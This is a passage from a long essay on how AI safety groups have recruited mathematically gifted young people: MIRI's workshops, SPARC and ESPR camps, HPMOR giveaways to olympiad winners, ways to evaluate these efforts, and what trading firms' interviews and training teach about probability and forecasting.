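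The problem is close to what contestants are good at. It takes a paragraph to state and needs little background beyond logic, and once someone finds the right idea, others can check it quickly. Unlike IMO contestants, the participants had no guarantee that a solution existed, although they started from a question that other researchers had already made precise.

Löb's theorem also poses a problem for Friendly AI. Suppose an AI will rewrite its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also acts on proofs and uses the same formal system, the old version has to trust those proofs, which means proving that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about every sentence could prove every sentence, including false ones. An AI that reasons this way can approve a successor with a weaker system, but not one with a system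 as strong as its own. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle and spent much of the July, November and December workshops on it.

The mathematics is sound, but its value for AI safety is harder to judge. Today's large AI systems learn from data and do not choose their actions by searching for formal proofs, so neither result applies to them directly. MIRI could reply that it was trying to understand trustworthy reasoning in general, starting with the cleanest case. That is a sensible way to do mathematics, but the understanding was not guaranteed to carry over to the systems companies built.

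### What MIRI learned, and the case of Nate Soares

By its own account, MIRI published about as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012 combined. The comparison favors 2013 because MIRI had not previously focused on publishing such research. Counting unpublished work, MIRI thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than all the workshops did in 2013.

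The participants were bright, but nearly all were under thirty and had published little. MIRI concluded that it needed more experienced researchers, who would know related results and productive ways of working and could write papers that would pass peer review. This was a predictable drawback of the 2012 plan, in which Muehlhauser had set out to find people before they had careers. One reader had warned him not to rule out established mathematicians who might take an interest later, naming as an example John Baez, who went on to attend the December 2013 workshop.

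Established researchers also complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to make. This undercut one of the main reasons for choosing mathematics, that outsiders could pick up a clear problem quickly. Participants did less independent work after the workshops than MIRI had hoped.

MIRI had also expected mathematicians to contribute whether or not they cared about AI. It still thought they could, since it had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But Muehlhauser observed that people who thought of a problem as pure mathematics could spend all day on a very similar one that was useless for Friendly AI. Most of the new ideas came from people who kept the purpose in mind. Muehlhauser's 2012 plan had required commitment mainly to keep people from leaving, but commitment now appeared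 to affect the quality of the research as well.

In March 2013 MIRI published a list of recommended courses and textbooks for people who wanted to do its kind of research, much as the LessWrong reader had suggested. Soares, who was working at Google, worked through much of the list and attended the December workshop. MIRI said he could not have attended without studying several of the books. Muehlhauser said that Soares showed at the workshop that he could contribute in several ways, including by writing. Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015.

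One success does not show that the reading list worked well in general. Only about a dozen people contacted MIRI about it in 2013, though many more looked at the page. Soares may also have already had unusual mathematical ability and lacked only the knowledge, in which case Muehlhauser was right about what can be taught. But Soares did not come to MIRI's attention through contest scores. The list cost almost nothing to publish, and it let applicants show persistence and interest in the subject, which Muehlhauser could not have learned from a list of medalists.

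### From summer fellows to a change of direction

MIRI tried other formats over the next few years. In May 2014 it held a workshop only for people who had attended before, so that nobody needed an introduction. Between May and August 2015 it ran six introductory workshops, most with about ten participants, for researchers from a range of backgrounds.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program began in July 2015. CFAR ran it for MIRI as a free three-week course meant to improve participants' technical research on alignment. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal requirements, and they planned for people at different levels to teach one another. They thought of the programme so late that they advertised it before knowing whether they could find the fourteen good participants they needed. Applications were better than they had feared, which they attributed partly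 to a change in opinion over the previous year that had made AI risk easier to discuss with strong mathematicians. The programme ran again in later summers.

From 2016 MIRI also looked for people with different training. In May and June it held four workshops with academics and industry researchers on topics such as making AI systems more transparent and specifying what people want from them. In August it began a series for people with machine learning backgrounds on safety problems they could model in existing systems. MIRI held another workshop in November 2017 to compare its mathematical approach with the approach of Christiano, who was by then at OpenAI. Christiano had also attended MIRI's workshops in 2013, so the number of people MIRI hired understates the workshops' effect on the wider field.

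As more of the field's work moved to machine learning, the case for selecting by contest results weakened. Sam Bowman had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years. He wrote that he would almost always prefer a candidate in the top tenth on two or three of the other skills that research requires to one with world-class IMO results who was no better than the 70th percentile on those skills. He was comparing people who were already interested in alignment research and could do well in a science degree, and extra mathematical talent probably matters less within that group than among teenagers in general. His view is therefore compatible with the SPARC selector's defence of contests, which was about judging people before they had done any research.

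MIRI eventually moved away from the work it had recruited mathematicians to do. By the early 2020s Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on their own alignment research. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares, whom MIRI had hired to work on mathematical problems, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in September 2025. The book, written for the general public, calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

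## Summer camps and free books for olympiad students

### SPARC

Nearly everyone at MIRI's workshops was under thirty, but they had finished school. The summer camp SPARC, which Muehlhauser had named as a way to reach younger people, took high school students. Davey lists its founders as Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Christiano was the IMO medalist in the LessWrong argument over using contests as filters, and Steinhardt was one of the critics of MIRI's strategy.

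The organisers started with students who had top national rankings in maths contests. They invited 30 to 35 each summer to a free two-week camp, and by the second year they also took applications online. Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey that he and his colleagues had also tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, who did well because they brought something the olympiad students lacked.

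For 2013 the organisers planned classes on mathematical tools for large decisions, such as ways to judge how risky a public policy is or how efficiently a charity spends its money. Students would also learn to notice common errors of judgement and to work in teams, which included practice at talking to strangers. Zhang reasoned that a teenager should ask what additional knowledge would help most, and that for an olympiad winner the answer is seldom more mathematics.

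The camp held more than ten classes on AI and its risks in 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt taught machine learning, Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and John Schulman of OpenAI taught optimisation. Half of all classes became optional in 2017, but students still filled them. The founders thought conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, so they set aside time for one-to-one talks.

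Evan Chen, an olympiad teacher, attended SPARC as a student and listed what he had learned in *Things SPARC*. He had begun to apply expected value to ordinary life, reasoning that the downside of trying a new activity is fixed while the benefit may be huge. He had learned to distinguish 90% confidence from 70% confidence. Both skills are useful in trading. He had also become more willing to take unconventional paths, such as essentially dropping out of high school to train for the IMO.

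In 2026 SPARC took about 30 students. Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for applicants, gives the location as California State University East Bay and the dates as 22 July to 1 August. Three of the students had been to the IMO, according to the organisers' appeal for donations on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects. That is about one in ten, but it can't be compared with the majority of olympiad winners that Davey reported in 2018, because that figure included winners of any maths or computing olympiad.

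SPARC's organisers now list "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among the camp's main topics. Its AI safety teachers have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train newcomers to the field. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, a Hudson River Trading employee is on the staff, and guest speakers have come from Anthropic and Citadel. Students can therefore meet people from AI safety and from trading in the same fortnight, before most have chosen a degree. The camp costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year, and quantitative trading firms have given $120,000. The organisers say they would rather not have these firms as their only sponsors.

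It is much harder to say what became of the alumni. In 2018 Davey mentioned a few who were interested in AI and had founded a company making spreadsheets for finance, and others who were running a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. Zhang compared the alumni's social groups to little sparks and said he didn't know what they would become. On Manifund the organisers say that alumni have founded highly valued companies and published notable research. The organisers chose these examples themselves, and Davey's article appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity that had funded the camp. Fifteen camps of about 30 students make roughly 450 alumni, and a count of how many work on AI safety would be more useful than any of these examples.

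### What SPARC's funders wanted

The institute recommended $88,050 for SPARC, with Steinhardt in charge. The proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023), argued that AI's effect on society depends partly on who builds it, so the next generation of AI researchers should be thoughtful and concerned about safety. The camp would teach "extraordinarily gifted high school students" about AI and about biases in their own thinking, and help them choose a career that did a lot of good, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration".

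Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave far more. Its *Center for applied rationality* (2016) describes the foundation's first grant, which gave CFAR, the organization responsible for the camp, $304,000 for 2016 and 2017. Much of the case for the grant was practical. Instructors were spending too much time on logistics, and the money would let CFAR hire someone to handle them, hold more alumni events and keep some cash in reserve. The foundation's main worry, a mild one, was whether CFAR would manage the new employee well.

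Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $560,000 over two years. It expected the camp to broaden the horizons of some students with extremely high potential. It was especially interested in the possibility that they would become more aware of effective altruism and the issues effective altruists care about.

Together the two grants come to $864,000 over four years, or $216,000 a year, which is more than the camp now costs to run. With 35 students a year, that is about $6,200 each. This is a lot for two weeks of teaching, but the foundation hoped that some of the students would become alignment researchers. If one student in a hundred became a good alignment researcher because of SPARC, each of these researchers would have cost about $620,000. The grants would be a bargain at one in ten, or about $62,000 each, and poor value at one in a thousand, or about $6.2 million each. The funders had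 sensible reasons to think the fraction might be high, but neither grant depended on measuring it.

### The European camps

SPARC's European counterpart began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, according to FABRIC, the organisation that runs it. The camp moved to the UK in 2017 under the name ESPR (now short for the European Summer Program on Rationality), and Jan Kulveit took over as director in 2019. It had received $510,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to *European Summer Program on Rationality*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The camp's past participants include IMO gold medalists.

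Davey described ESPR as explicitly focused on AI risk, but the organisers advertise it as a workshop for mathematically talented students who want to understand themselves and the world. FABRIC now runs a separate camp called PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, for students interested in AI and in minds generally. According to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19 and PAIR takes them up to 21. Both are free and offer help with travel costs. A separate AI camp seems a good idea, because students who apply to PAIR know what the subject will be.

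### The $28,000 grant for HPMOR

In its first round of 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses effective altruist donors' money for projects meant to improve the distant future, recommended $28,000 to give olympiad contestants printed copies of HPMOR. In Yudkowsky's novel, which is about 2,000 pages long and free to read online, a scientifically minded Harry Potter investigates how magic works. Mikhail Yagudin had applied for the money on behalf of a Russian effective altruist group. The organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg were willing to hand out the books as prizes. About 650 contestants would receive copies, including the half or so who won no medal, at about $43 each.

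Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant for the fund, thought that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants were also young enough to change their plans, since many had not yet chosen a university. He thought an engaging book about scientific thinking could help them make better decisions about their lives and about humanity's future. He had been to SPARC events and found the students altruistic and eager to improve their thinking. He admitted that the weakest part of the case was that he didn't know Yagudin or the team.

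One reader objected at length, arguing that if the aim was to bring olympiad winners into effective altruism, cheaper books on the subject and a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer made more sense than a novel that hardly mentions it. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the reader thought these teenagers needed the lesson less than any others. The reader also disliked the oral agreements that the Russian group had made with the contests before it had any money, and thought the movement had provided neither the evidence nor the careful analysis it told donors it relied on.

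Yagudin explained that he had promised the contests nothing and only asked whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Organisers he contacted had read HPMOR themselves, which was a large part of why they agreed, and he doubted that they would have given out a book about effective altruism. Another supporter of the grant disagreed that olympiad winners already reason well, having met many students at Oxford who could calculate very effectively but could not apply the mathematics to anything practical. Habryka pointed out that the fund's website warned donors that it favoured new organisations over established ones.

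Some readers also objected to the weight of the four-hardcover set, about two kilograms, and thought that one small volume of the opening chapters would be enough to get people to continue online. Habryka replied that a large prize feels more important and that people can lend a printed book. He had lent his own copy to at least five people and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had sent a link.

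The grant's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Habryka wrote that it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join the effective altruism community, and another commenter preferred HPMOR to the alternatives because it wasn't an attempt to recruit anyone. Yagudin, however, shared the critic's worry that the book had too little to do with effective altruism, and hoped to make up for this with a leaflet and with SPARC and ESPR. The leaflet was necessary only if the books were a first step in recruitment, in which case the critic was right to ask whether something cheaper would work better.

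The critic asked for too much in one respect, because nobody could have had good evidence in 2019 about how HPMOR affects olympiad contestants. Nobody had given it to them on this scale, and a fund that waits for such evidence will never pay for anything new. But the grant could have produced some evidence cheaply if the fund had required Yagudin to find out what happened to the readers.

### Samin's Russian books

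People often confuse the 2019 grant with a larger project that began in Russia. Samin, who now runs two small AI safety non-profits, raised money from the Russian public to print 21,000 copies of HPMOR, each in three hardcover volumes. He says it was the most successful crowdfunding campaign in Russian history. About 11,000 copies went to the people who had paid for them. Samin has said that no effective altruist money went into the printing and that he had nothing to do with the 2019 grant, although Habryka had written that the applicants were coordinating with Samin's team.

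In December 2022 Samin began sending spare copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computing and the sciences. The winners had to request the book, and some had already read it. Many also asked for *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of AI. Delivery inside Russia cost about $5 to $10 a copy.

He set out the plan in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. Talented students would read the novel, pick up some of the values of effective altruism and share the book with friends. They would then learn about the movement and its careers advice by email, and some would go on to work on the problems that interested them most. As evidence, he wrote that most Russian effective altruists had come to the movement through HPMOR and then Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong.

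This evidence is weaker than it seems. It suggests that a large share of Russian effective altruists have read HPMOR, but the plan depends on the share of HPMOR's readers who become effective altruists, which could be much smaller. For example, a book with tens of thousands of readers could have led nearly everyone in a movement of a hundred people to join it, yet had no such effect on more than 99% of its readers.

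In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*, Samin (2025) reported that he had contact details for 1,500 winners, over 60 of them medalists at the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Only some of those still at school had been emailed, once, about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for talented school students, and a couple became fellows. Neither Samin nor any other Russian-speaking effective altruist had time to do more. He suggested that an AI safety researcher who spoke Russian should review the medalists individually, send the promising ones a short explanation of the risk and offer them a call. He thought that for most such researchers this would do more good than their technical work.

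Readers who had won medals themselves disagreed about the idea. One saw little use in targeting science olympiad medalists and no use in giving fan fiction to potential alignment researchers. Another had entered AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier and called the plan extremely reasonable. Samin added that an informatics gold medalist taking an AI safety training course had just contacted him. He also agreed with a commenter that the book worked mainly as an enjoyable introduction to a set of ideas, and less through what it taught. Supporters of the 2019 grant had instead valued the book for its lessons in reasoning.

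In May 2026 Samin reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* that over half of the people who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. He still had 5,500 copies and was still asking for ideas about what to do with the readers. The ratings show that many olympiad students enjoy HPMOR, which is useful to know before giving it to more of them. But the students had asked for the book, so one would expect them to like it, and their enjoyment doesn't show that it changed their plans.

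### The objection to recruiting school students

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Samin's post wrote, "This screams 'cult tactic' to me," and asked whether the point of effective altruism was to identify valuable people and get them to help the effective altruist community. Samin seemed baffled by the objection. He replied that he wanted people who could help with what is probably humanity's most important problem to learn about it, and to be able to work on it if they chose to.

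There is perhaps nothing wrong with recruiting adults this way, since universities, armies and trading firms all look for talented people and tell them why their work matters. The objection is stronger for a sixteen-year-old, who has heard fewer arguments of this kind and may find it hard to disagree with older people she admires who have just given her a free summer camp. Samin invited the objection by writing that it could be very valuable to "alignment-pill" the winners, which sounds more like persuading them than letting them decide.

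SPARC responds that it exposes students to ideas without pressing them to adopt any. "We don't push the students to become EA," Zhang told Davey, and he said the camp would be equally pleased to produce leaders in medicine or law. Habryka made a similar distinction about the books, writing that adults who deal with minors should respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure that teenagers may not have learned to handle. He was reassured that the olympiads would hand out the books, because they had experience protecting children. One commenter said it would be good if some readers thought for themselves and concluded that effective altruism had major flaws.

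These are good principles, and nothing suggests that the camps mistreated anyone, but a camp can influence students without pushing them. SPARC's founders thought that conversations outside class often mattered more than the lessons, and the organisers of ESPR and PAIR say that much of the benefit comes from the company of other students and older people. A former student wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* about the importance of finding one's "tribe". If a teenager's new friends and the instructors she most admires all think that AI may kill everyone, she will feel some pressure to agree, however careful the instructors are in class.

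The fairest test is whether students and their parents know what the organisers and funders hope for. The same former student wrote that people around CFAR had started SPARC "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA", though its focus had since broadened. In the proposal to the Future of Life Institute, AI safety was a primary consideration in the careers advice. A parent would not have learned of this interest in AI from the sentence in which SPARC (2021) described itself as a programme that trains talented high schoolers to develop quantitative skills and apply them to themselves and the world.

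There are innocent explanations for the difference. Applicants to an AI safety funder emphasise AI safety, a one-line description has to leave most things out, and by 2026 SPARC openly listed AI safety among its subjects. The 2019 book grant is harder to defend on this point. Yagudin said that, because of the risk to the movement's reputation, he had not approached the olympiad organisers as an effective altruist. Habryka was relying on those organisers to protect the students, which they could have done better if they had known who was offering the books and why.

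### How to find out whether any of it works

Some of SPARC's alumni and HPMOR's readers would have found their way to AI safety anyway, through LessWrong or a friend at university. Students who apply to a rationality camp or send off for a 2,000-page book about scientific thinking are already more likely than most to do so. Measuring what the camp or the book added would require a comparison with similar students who didn't attend the camp or receive the book.

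A small lottery could test whether SPARC affects what its students go on to do. Each year, the organisers could admit their twenty strongest applicants as usual and draw lots for the last ten places among twenty others they judged equally good. After ten years, they would have 100 students who won a place in the draw and 100 who didn't, and could use public sources to look up what all of them were doing, as Agarwal and Gaule did with IMO contestants. Groups of that size would probably be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 25% in the share working on AI safety, but could easily miss a smaller one. Some applicants who lost the draw would go to ESPR instead, which would make SPARC's effect look smaller than it was.

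Testing the books would take far more people than testing a camp, because each book presumably has a much smaller effect. Suppose that one olympiad winner in 200 would end up in AI safety anyway, and that a free copy of HPMOR doubles this to one in 100. At $43 a copy, each additional researcher would cost less than $9,000, which would be an excellent use of money. But an experiment would need about 4,700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If Samin had given books to a random half of his 1,500 winners, he might have expected seven or eight future researchers in that half and about four in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

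He could have measured a more common outcome than a career. If the book raised the share of students who took an AI safety course within three years from 5% to 10%, about 430 students in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The comparison group could receive a popular science book at first and HPMOR after the three years, so that nobody lost much by taking part. Some of them would read the novel anyway because it is free online, so the experiment would measure the effect of giving away printed copies, which is what the donors are paying for.

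Samin can no longer randomise the copies he has already sent. He could compare his winners with those from the years just before he started, who were never offered the book, but the later students would probably have become more interested in AI anyway, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few weeks before the first parcels. The remaining 5,500 copies are several times as many as the smaller experiment needs, if he can find the students. He also has the addresses of the 1,500 people who already own the book, and could ask them what they are working on now and where they first heard about the risks of AI.

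## What trading firms test for and teach

Trading firms recruit many of the same young mathematicians a few years after the camps do, and they soon find out whether they chose well, because traders make or lose money every day. Jane Street and Susquehanna, which both sponsor the American maths contests, say a good deal publicly about how they choose and train people, and candidates and former employees have described much of the rest.

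### The interviews

According to an account in Glassdoor's *Trading Interview* (2014), a candidate who interviewed at Jane Street in April 2014 had to calculate 12% of 72, 2,000,000 − 2,022 and 27 × 32 without pen, paper or calculator. The candidate also had to find the chance of drawing two sixes in a row from a pack with no aces, which is 1 in 188. The interviewer then asked how confident the candidate was of having at least two of the four answers right, at least three, and all four. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer should be only about 66% sure of all four, if the mistakes are independent. IMO contestants never have to say how confident they are, and a wrong answer gets the same mark whether or not they know it is wrong.

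Some interview questions require candidates to consider the interviewer's incentives. Glassdoor's *Assistant Trader Interview* (2011), a page to which candidates kept adding anonymous accounts, includes a puzzle with 100 green and 100 red marbles. The interviewer divides them between two bags however she likes, with at least one in each. The candidate draws a marble without knowing how she divided them and wins $100 if it is green. Because the interviewer pays, she should put a single red marble in one bag and all the others in the second. If the candidate is equally likely to get either bag, the chance of a green marble is half of 100/199, so the game is worth about $25, rather than the $50 a candidate might expect because half the marbles are green.

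Someone who got a trading job in 2016 describes running out of time on a dice problem in the third phone interview and having to give a 90% confidence interval instead, a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. After some discussion, the interviewer offered a bet on favourable terms, which the candidate was happy to accept. The interviewer then asked how likely it was that she knew the answer and the candidate was wrong. The candidate admitted that it was very likely, received a warning about adverse selection, and went through to the final round.

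That round was seven hours of betting games. The candidate started with 100 chips and finished with almost 200. Interns at the firm face something similar at the end of the summer. According to Hobart, one question requires them to bet on how long they will take to answer it. He thinks the firm wants people who know when to take a risk but won't stake everything on one bet, however good it looks.

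None of this takes much advanced mathematics. A London trader in Jane Street's *Get to Know Us* says that a first-year university course in probability is about the right level. The firm also publishes a pack of cards with a probability puzzle on each, but Jane Street's *Probability Playing Cards* warns that most of the puzzles are far harder than anything a candidate needs. Candidates can also practise, so an interview result, like an olympiad score, partly measures preparation. McDougall's *Quant Trading Guide* grew out of the notes one candidate made over months of preparing for trading interviews. It has chapters on logic, maths, strategy games and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity the candidate can't look up.

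Ricki Heicklen, who traded American shares at Jane Street for two and a half years, thinks firms rely on puzzles because they have few other ways to judge applicants. A software company can test whether applicants program well, since people can learn to program at home. Hardly anyone learns to trade well outside a trading firm, so the firms look for raw intelligence and teach trading themselves, she told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie (McKenzie, *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen*).

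### Quoting a price to someone who may know more

In most of the betting games, candidates have to make a market, as the firm does for its customers. Suppose a game pays $1 for each spot on a rolled die, so a roll is worth $3.50 on average. A candidate following Jane Street's interview guide would quote "3 at 4, 10 up", according to the finance jobs site eFinancialCareers. This means the candidate would buy up to ten rolls at $3 each or sell up to ten at $4, gaining 50 cents a roll on average either way. It does not matter who accepts, because nobody knows how a fair die will land.

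Traders have to change their prices when they get new information. The candidate who got the job in 2016 had to make a market four points wide on the sum of four dice, which the interviewer rolled one at a time. The average sum is 14, so a candidate could sensibly offer to buy at 12 and sell at 16. If the first die comes up six, the average rises to 16.5, and a candidate who still offers to sell at 16 would lose half a point on average. The interviewer also kept proposing trades on other quantities, such as the product of the two highest rolls.

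Setting a price is harder when the customer may know something the firm doesn't. Suppose a contract pays $100 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the firm puts the chance at 50%. One customer in five knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The firm cannot tell which customers know.

If the firm offers 100 contracts of this kind on different events, each to one customer, 50 of the events should happen. In those 50 cases, all 10 informed customers buy, and so do 20 of the other 40. In the remaining 50, all 10 informed customers sell, and 20 of the other 40 buy. The firm makes 50 sales, 30 of them on events that will happen, so a purchase should raise its estimate of the event's probability from 50% to 60%.

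If the firm sells at $50, it takes in $2,500, pays out $3,000 and loses $10 on each contract. It must charge at least $60 to break even. At that price, the 10 informed buyers gain $40 each and the 40 uninformed buyers lose an average of $10 each, so $400 passes from the second group to the first and the firm earns nothing. By the same reasoning, the firm should pay no more than $40 when a customer wants to sell.

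The firm also has to change its prices after every trade. After one customer buys a contract, a purchase by a second, unconnected customer would raise the probability of the event from 60% to about 69%, so the next selling price must be at least $69. The opening prices depend on what share of customers is informed. If half are, the firm has to open at $25 and $75. If all are, it can avoid a loss only by quoting $0 and $100, and trade stops. A real market can move towards this point, because wide prices drive away people with ordinary reasons to trade and leave a larger share of informed customers. The arithmetic is easy if the firm knows that one customer in five is informed, but in practice it has to guess that share.

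Heicklen would teach a beginner about adverse selection first. An order makes no money unless somebody accepts it, so a trader should judge it only by the cases in which somebody does. She also tells students to have an explanation for why a good trade is still available, such as that they are the first to see it or that the other side wants something different. Sometimes the explanation is a bad sign. McKenzie gives the example of start-ups that raise $1,000 at a time from the public, usually after professional investors have turned them down. A small AI safety funder can similarly ask why larger funders turned down a project, though they may just have had other priorities.

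### Poker, mock markets and Figgie

New traders at Susquehanna spend at least 100 hours of their ten-week training playing cards, according to MontCo Today's *Susquehanna International Group Trains its Bala-Cynwyd Traders with Poker* (2024), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. They don't play for money, and a co-founder sometimes joins in to see how well the recruits bluff. Joey, an assistant trader at the firm, described a week with mock trading after work on Monday and Tuesday and poker on Thursday. The group would play a couple of hands, then review the good and bad decisions with the teachers. Susquehanna has also recruited through a poker tournament for students in Australia, which guaranteed the top twenty an interview (Monash University, *Susquehanna International Group*).

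The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poker games as trader's test for making quick decisions* (2010) describes a Susquehanna course that, besides cards, included weeks of probability, statistics, finance, game theory and decision science for the thirty or so traders the firm hired each year. In one exercise from Susquehanna's *Game Theory*, 14 of 21 people feel pain on rainy days, and 6 of 8 do on dry days. Many readers notice the 14 and conclude that pain is more common in rain, although the rate is 67% on rainy days and 75% on dry ones. Susquehanna wants its traders to look for evidence against a price as well as for it. They should also notice that eight people are far too few to show that pain is more common in dry weather.

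Jane Street invented a card game called Figgie in 2013 and gives the rules in *How to Play*. The deck has 40 cards, with twelve in one suit, ten in each of two others and eight in the fourth, but players don't know which suit is which. The only valuable suit is the other one of the same colour as the twelve-card suit. A player dealt six spades should therefore suspect that spades are the twelve-card suit and start buying clubs. Everyone trades at once for four minutes. Each card of the valuable suit then earns $10 from the pot, and whoever holds the most of them takes the rest. A player with an uninformative hand can still learn a lot by watching what the others will pay for.

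A former Jane Street employee who ran parts of the intern training prefers Figgie to poker. *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics* (epistemics here means the skill of forming accurate beliefs) points out that in Texas hold 'em, the most popular form of poker, correct play means folding about three quarters of hands immediately, and most hands end without anyone showing their cards. By the post's estimate, players see about two hands revealed per hour, so a beginner who loses may not find out for a long time whether the cause was bad luck or bad play. In Figgie, everyone shows their cards at the end of each round, which gives a player 36 chances an hour to see why somebody else traded as they did.

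This opinion comes from someone who won Jane Street's Figgie championship in 2021 and claims no great skill at poker. They later added a note saying that a conversation with a poker teacher had changed their mind about what poker can do. Susquehanna's habit of stopping to discuss hands also partly answers the objection. The writer admits that Figgie favours quick thinkers and people who grew up with playing cards. Neither firm offers a comparison between trainees who played its games and trainees who didn't, so the case for both firms' games rests on teachers' experience.

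### From trading to LessWrong

Someone preparing for an internship interview posted Jane Street's guide on LessWrong as *Jane Street Interview Guide*, and remarked that not much in it would be new to readers there. Expected value, conditional probability, priors (the probabilities you hold before seeing new evidence) and adverse selection were already popular on the site. Traders therefore can't be credited with bringing probabilities and rough estimates into AI safety. Both groups could find these ideas in textbooks, and both attracted people who enjoy mathematical puzzles, but traders had more practice using the ideas against opponents when something was at stake.

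The blog post *Making Markets* (2019) recommends making markets in conversation. Someone asked how many people will come to a conference could give a 90% interval, but she loses nothing if it is wrong. If she answers "400 at 500" instead, anyone who expects more than 500 or fewer than 400 can bet against her. The method also suits yes-or-no questions, for which a 90% interval makes little sense. The post grants that intervals have one advantage, in that their width doesn't depend on who is listening. A market should be wider when the listener may know more, so it would be unwise to quote a narrow one on the release date of an AI model to somebody who works at the company.

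In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. In February 2026 Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, settled a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. He did not, and 888,006 contracts had changed hands in the week before, when Bezos and whoever planned his weekend presumably already knew the answer. Market makers, who quote prices, lose money to informed traders, but those traders also make the price more accurate. A community that uses prediction markets to learn about AI therefore has some reason to welcome traders whom market makers would rather avoid.

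Heicklen took the training itself outside the firm. After leaving Jane Street, she taught trading to high school students at the Atlas Fellowship, the programme that some of Samin's olympiad winners heard about by email. She then began running bootcamps at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley where LessWrong readers often meet. *Ricki Heicklen's Shortform* offers those readers $150 off and describes the course as a cross between the Jane Street internship, Manifest (a conference about prediction markets) and the team contests of an American summer camp. She had run six paid bootcamps within about a year. Arbor Summer Camp's *Trading Bootcamp* lists a three-day bootcamp with three instructors for $2,500.

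Ricki Heicklen claims that the course helps people make good decisions about life as well as money. In McKenzie's *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, she says that traders learn to get roughly the right answer quickly, because being first is often worth more than being exact. She also finds adverse selection in everyday life. An empty parking space in a crowded part of New York usually has a fire hydrant beside it, or somebody would have parked there. But she also looks for trades that are good because the two sides want different things, as when a student who wants the teacher's attention picks the class that nobody else has chosen. Her LessWrong series *Adverse Selection* applies that concept to other social settings.

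Heicklen teaches trading, not AI safety, so researchers who take her course have to work out for themselves where its lessons apply. Some applications are easy to see. For example, an AI company chooses which of its safety results to publish, and a reader should allow for that choice much as a market maker allows for informed customers. But a researcher trying to explain a strange experimental result usually has no opponent. Her difficulty is thinking of the right explanation, and poker and Figgie give little practice at that.

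### Whether the skill carries over to AI

Trading habits can mislead people even in a closely related job such as investing. In *Lessons from Susquehanna*, a trader who worked at the firm from 2000 to 2008 is grateful for the training but admits to having "overlearned" some of it. Traders in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) deal in small price differences between closely related assets. Rivals remove these differences quickly, so traders come to assume that prices are about right. The writer had learned to overlook the return that investors also earn for holding risky assets over long periods. Trading and investing use the same markets and much of the same mathematics, while forecasting advanced AI has far less in common with either.

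The biggest difference between trading and forecasting AI is how quickly feedback arrives. Suppose someone keeps giving a probability of 60% to events that happen half the time. They would need about 190 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the mistake by the usual statistical standard. A trader who makes twenty similar trades a day reaches that number in two weeks. A researcher who makes ten forecasts a year about AI, all of which can be checked within the year, would need nineteen years, and the technology would change greatly in that time.

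In practice her position is worse, because forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If progress is faster than she expects, she will probably be wrong in the same direction about test scores, company revenues and the number of jobs affected. She may learn little more from a hundred such questions than from a handful. Trades can also move together, as in a crash, but a trading firm sees many ordinary days between crashes.

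A forecaster can get more practice by asking smaller questions. One reader of *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics*, who thought Figgie was of little use outside a trading firm, had spent nine months reading the financial news and predicting how each story would develop. The reader also put probabilities on everyday events, such as a 65% chance of getting home within fifteen minutes, and reviewed the predictions that went wrong. They reported rarely being surprised by the news afterwards. This is one person's account of their own improvement, but the exercise takes little effort, and there is enough news about AI to try it on. It would first improve forecasts of next month's events. Whether it helps with a question about 2040 is much harder to check, because the answer won't be known until then.

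Market prices can also misstate the probability of distant events. If buyers can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a contract that is certain to pay $100 in ten years should sell for about $61 today, which someone could misread as a 61% probability.

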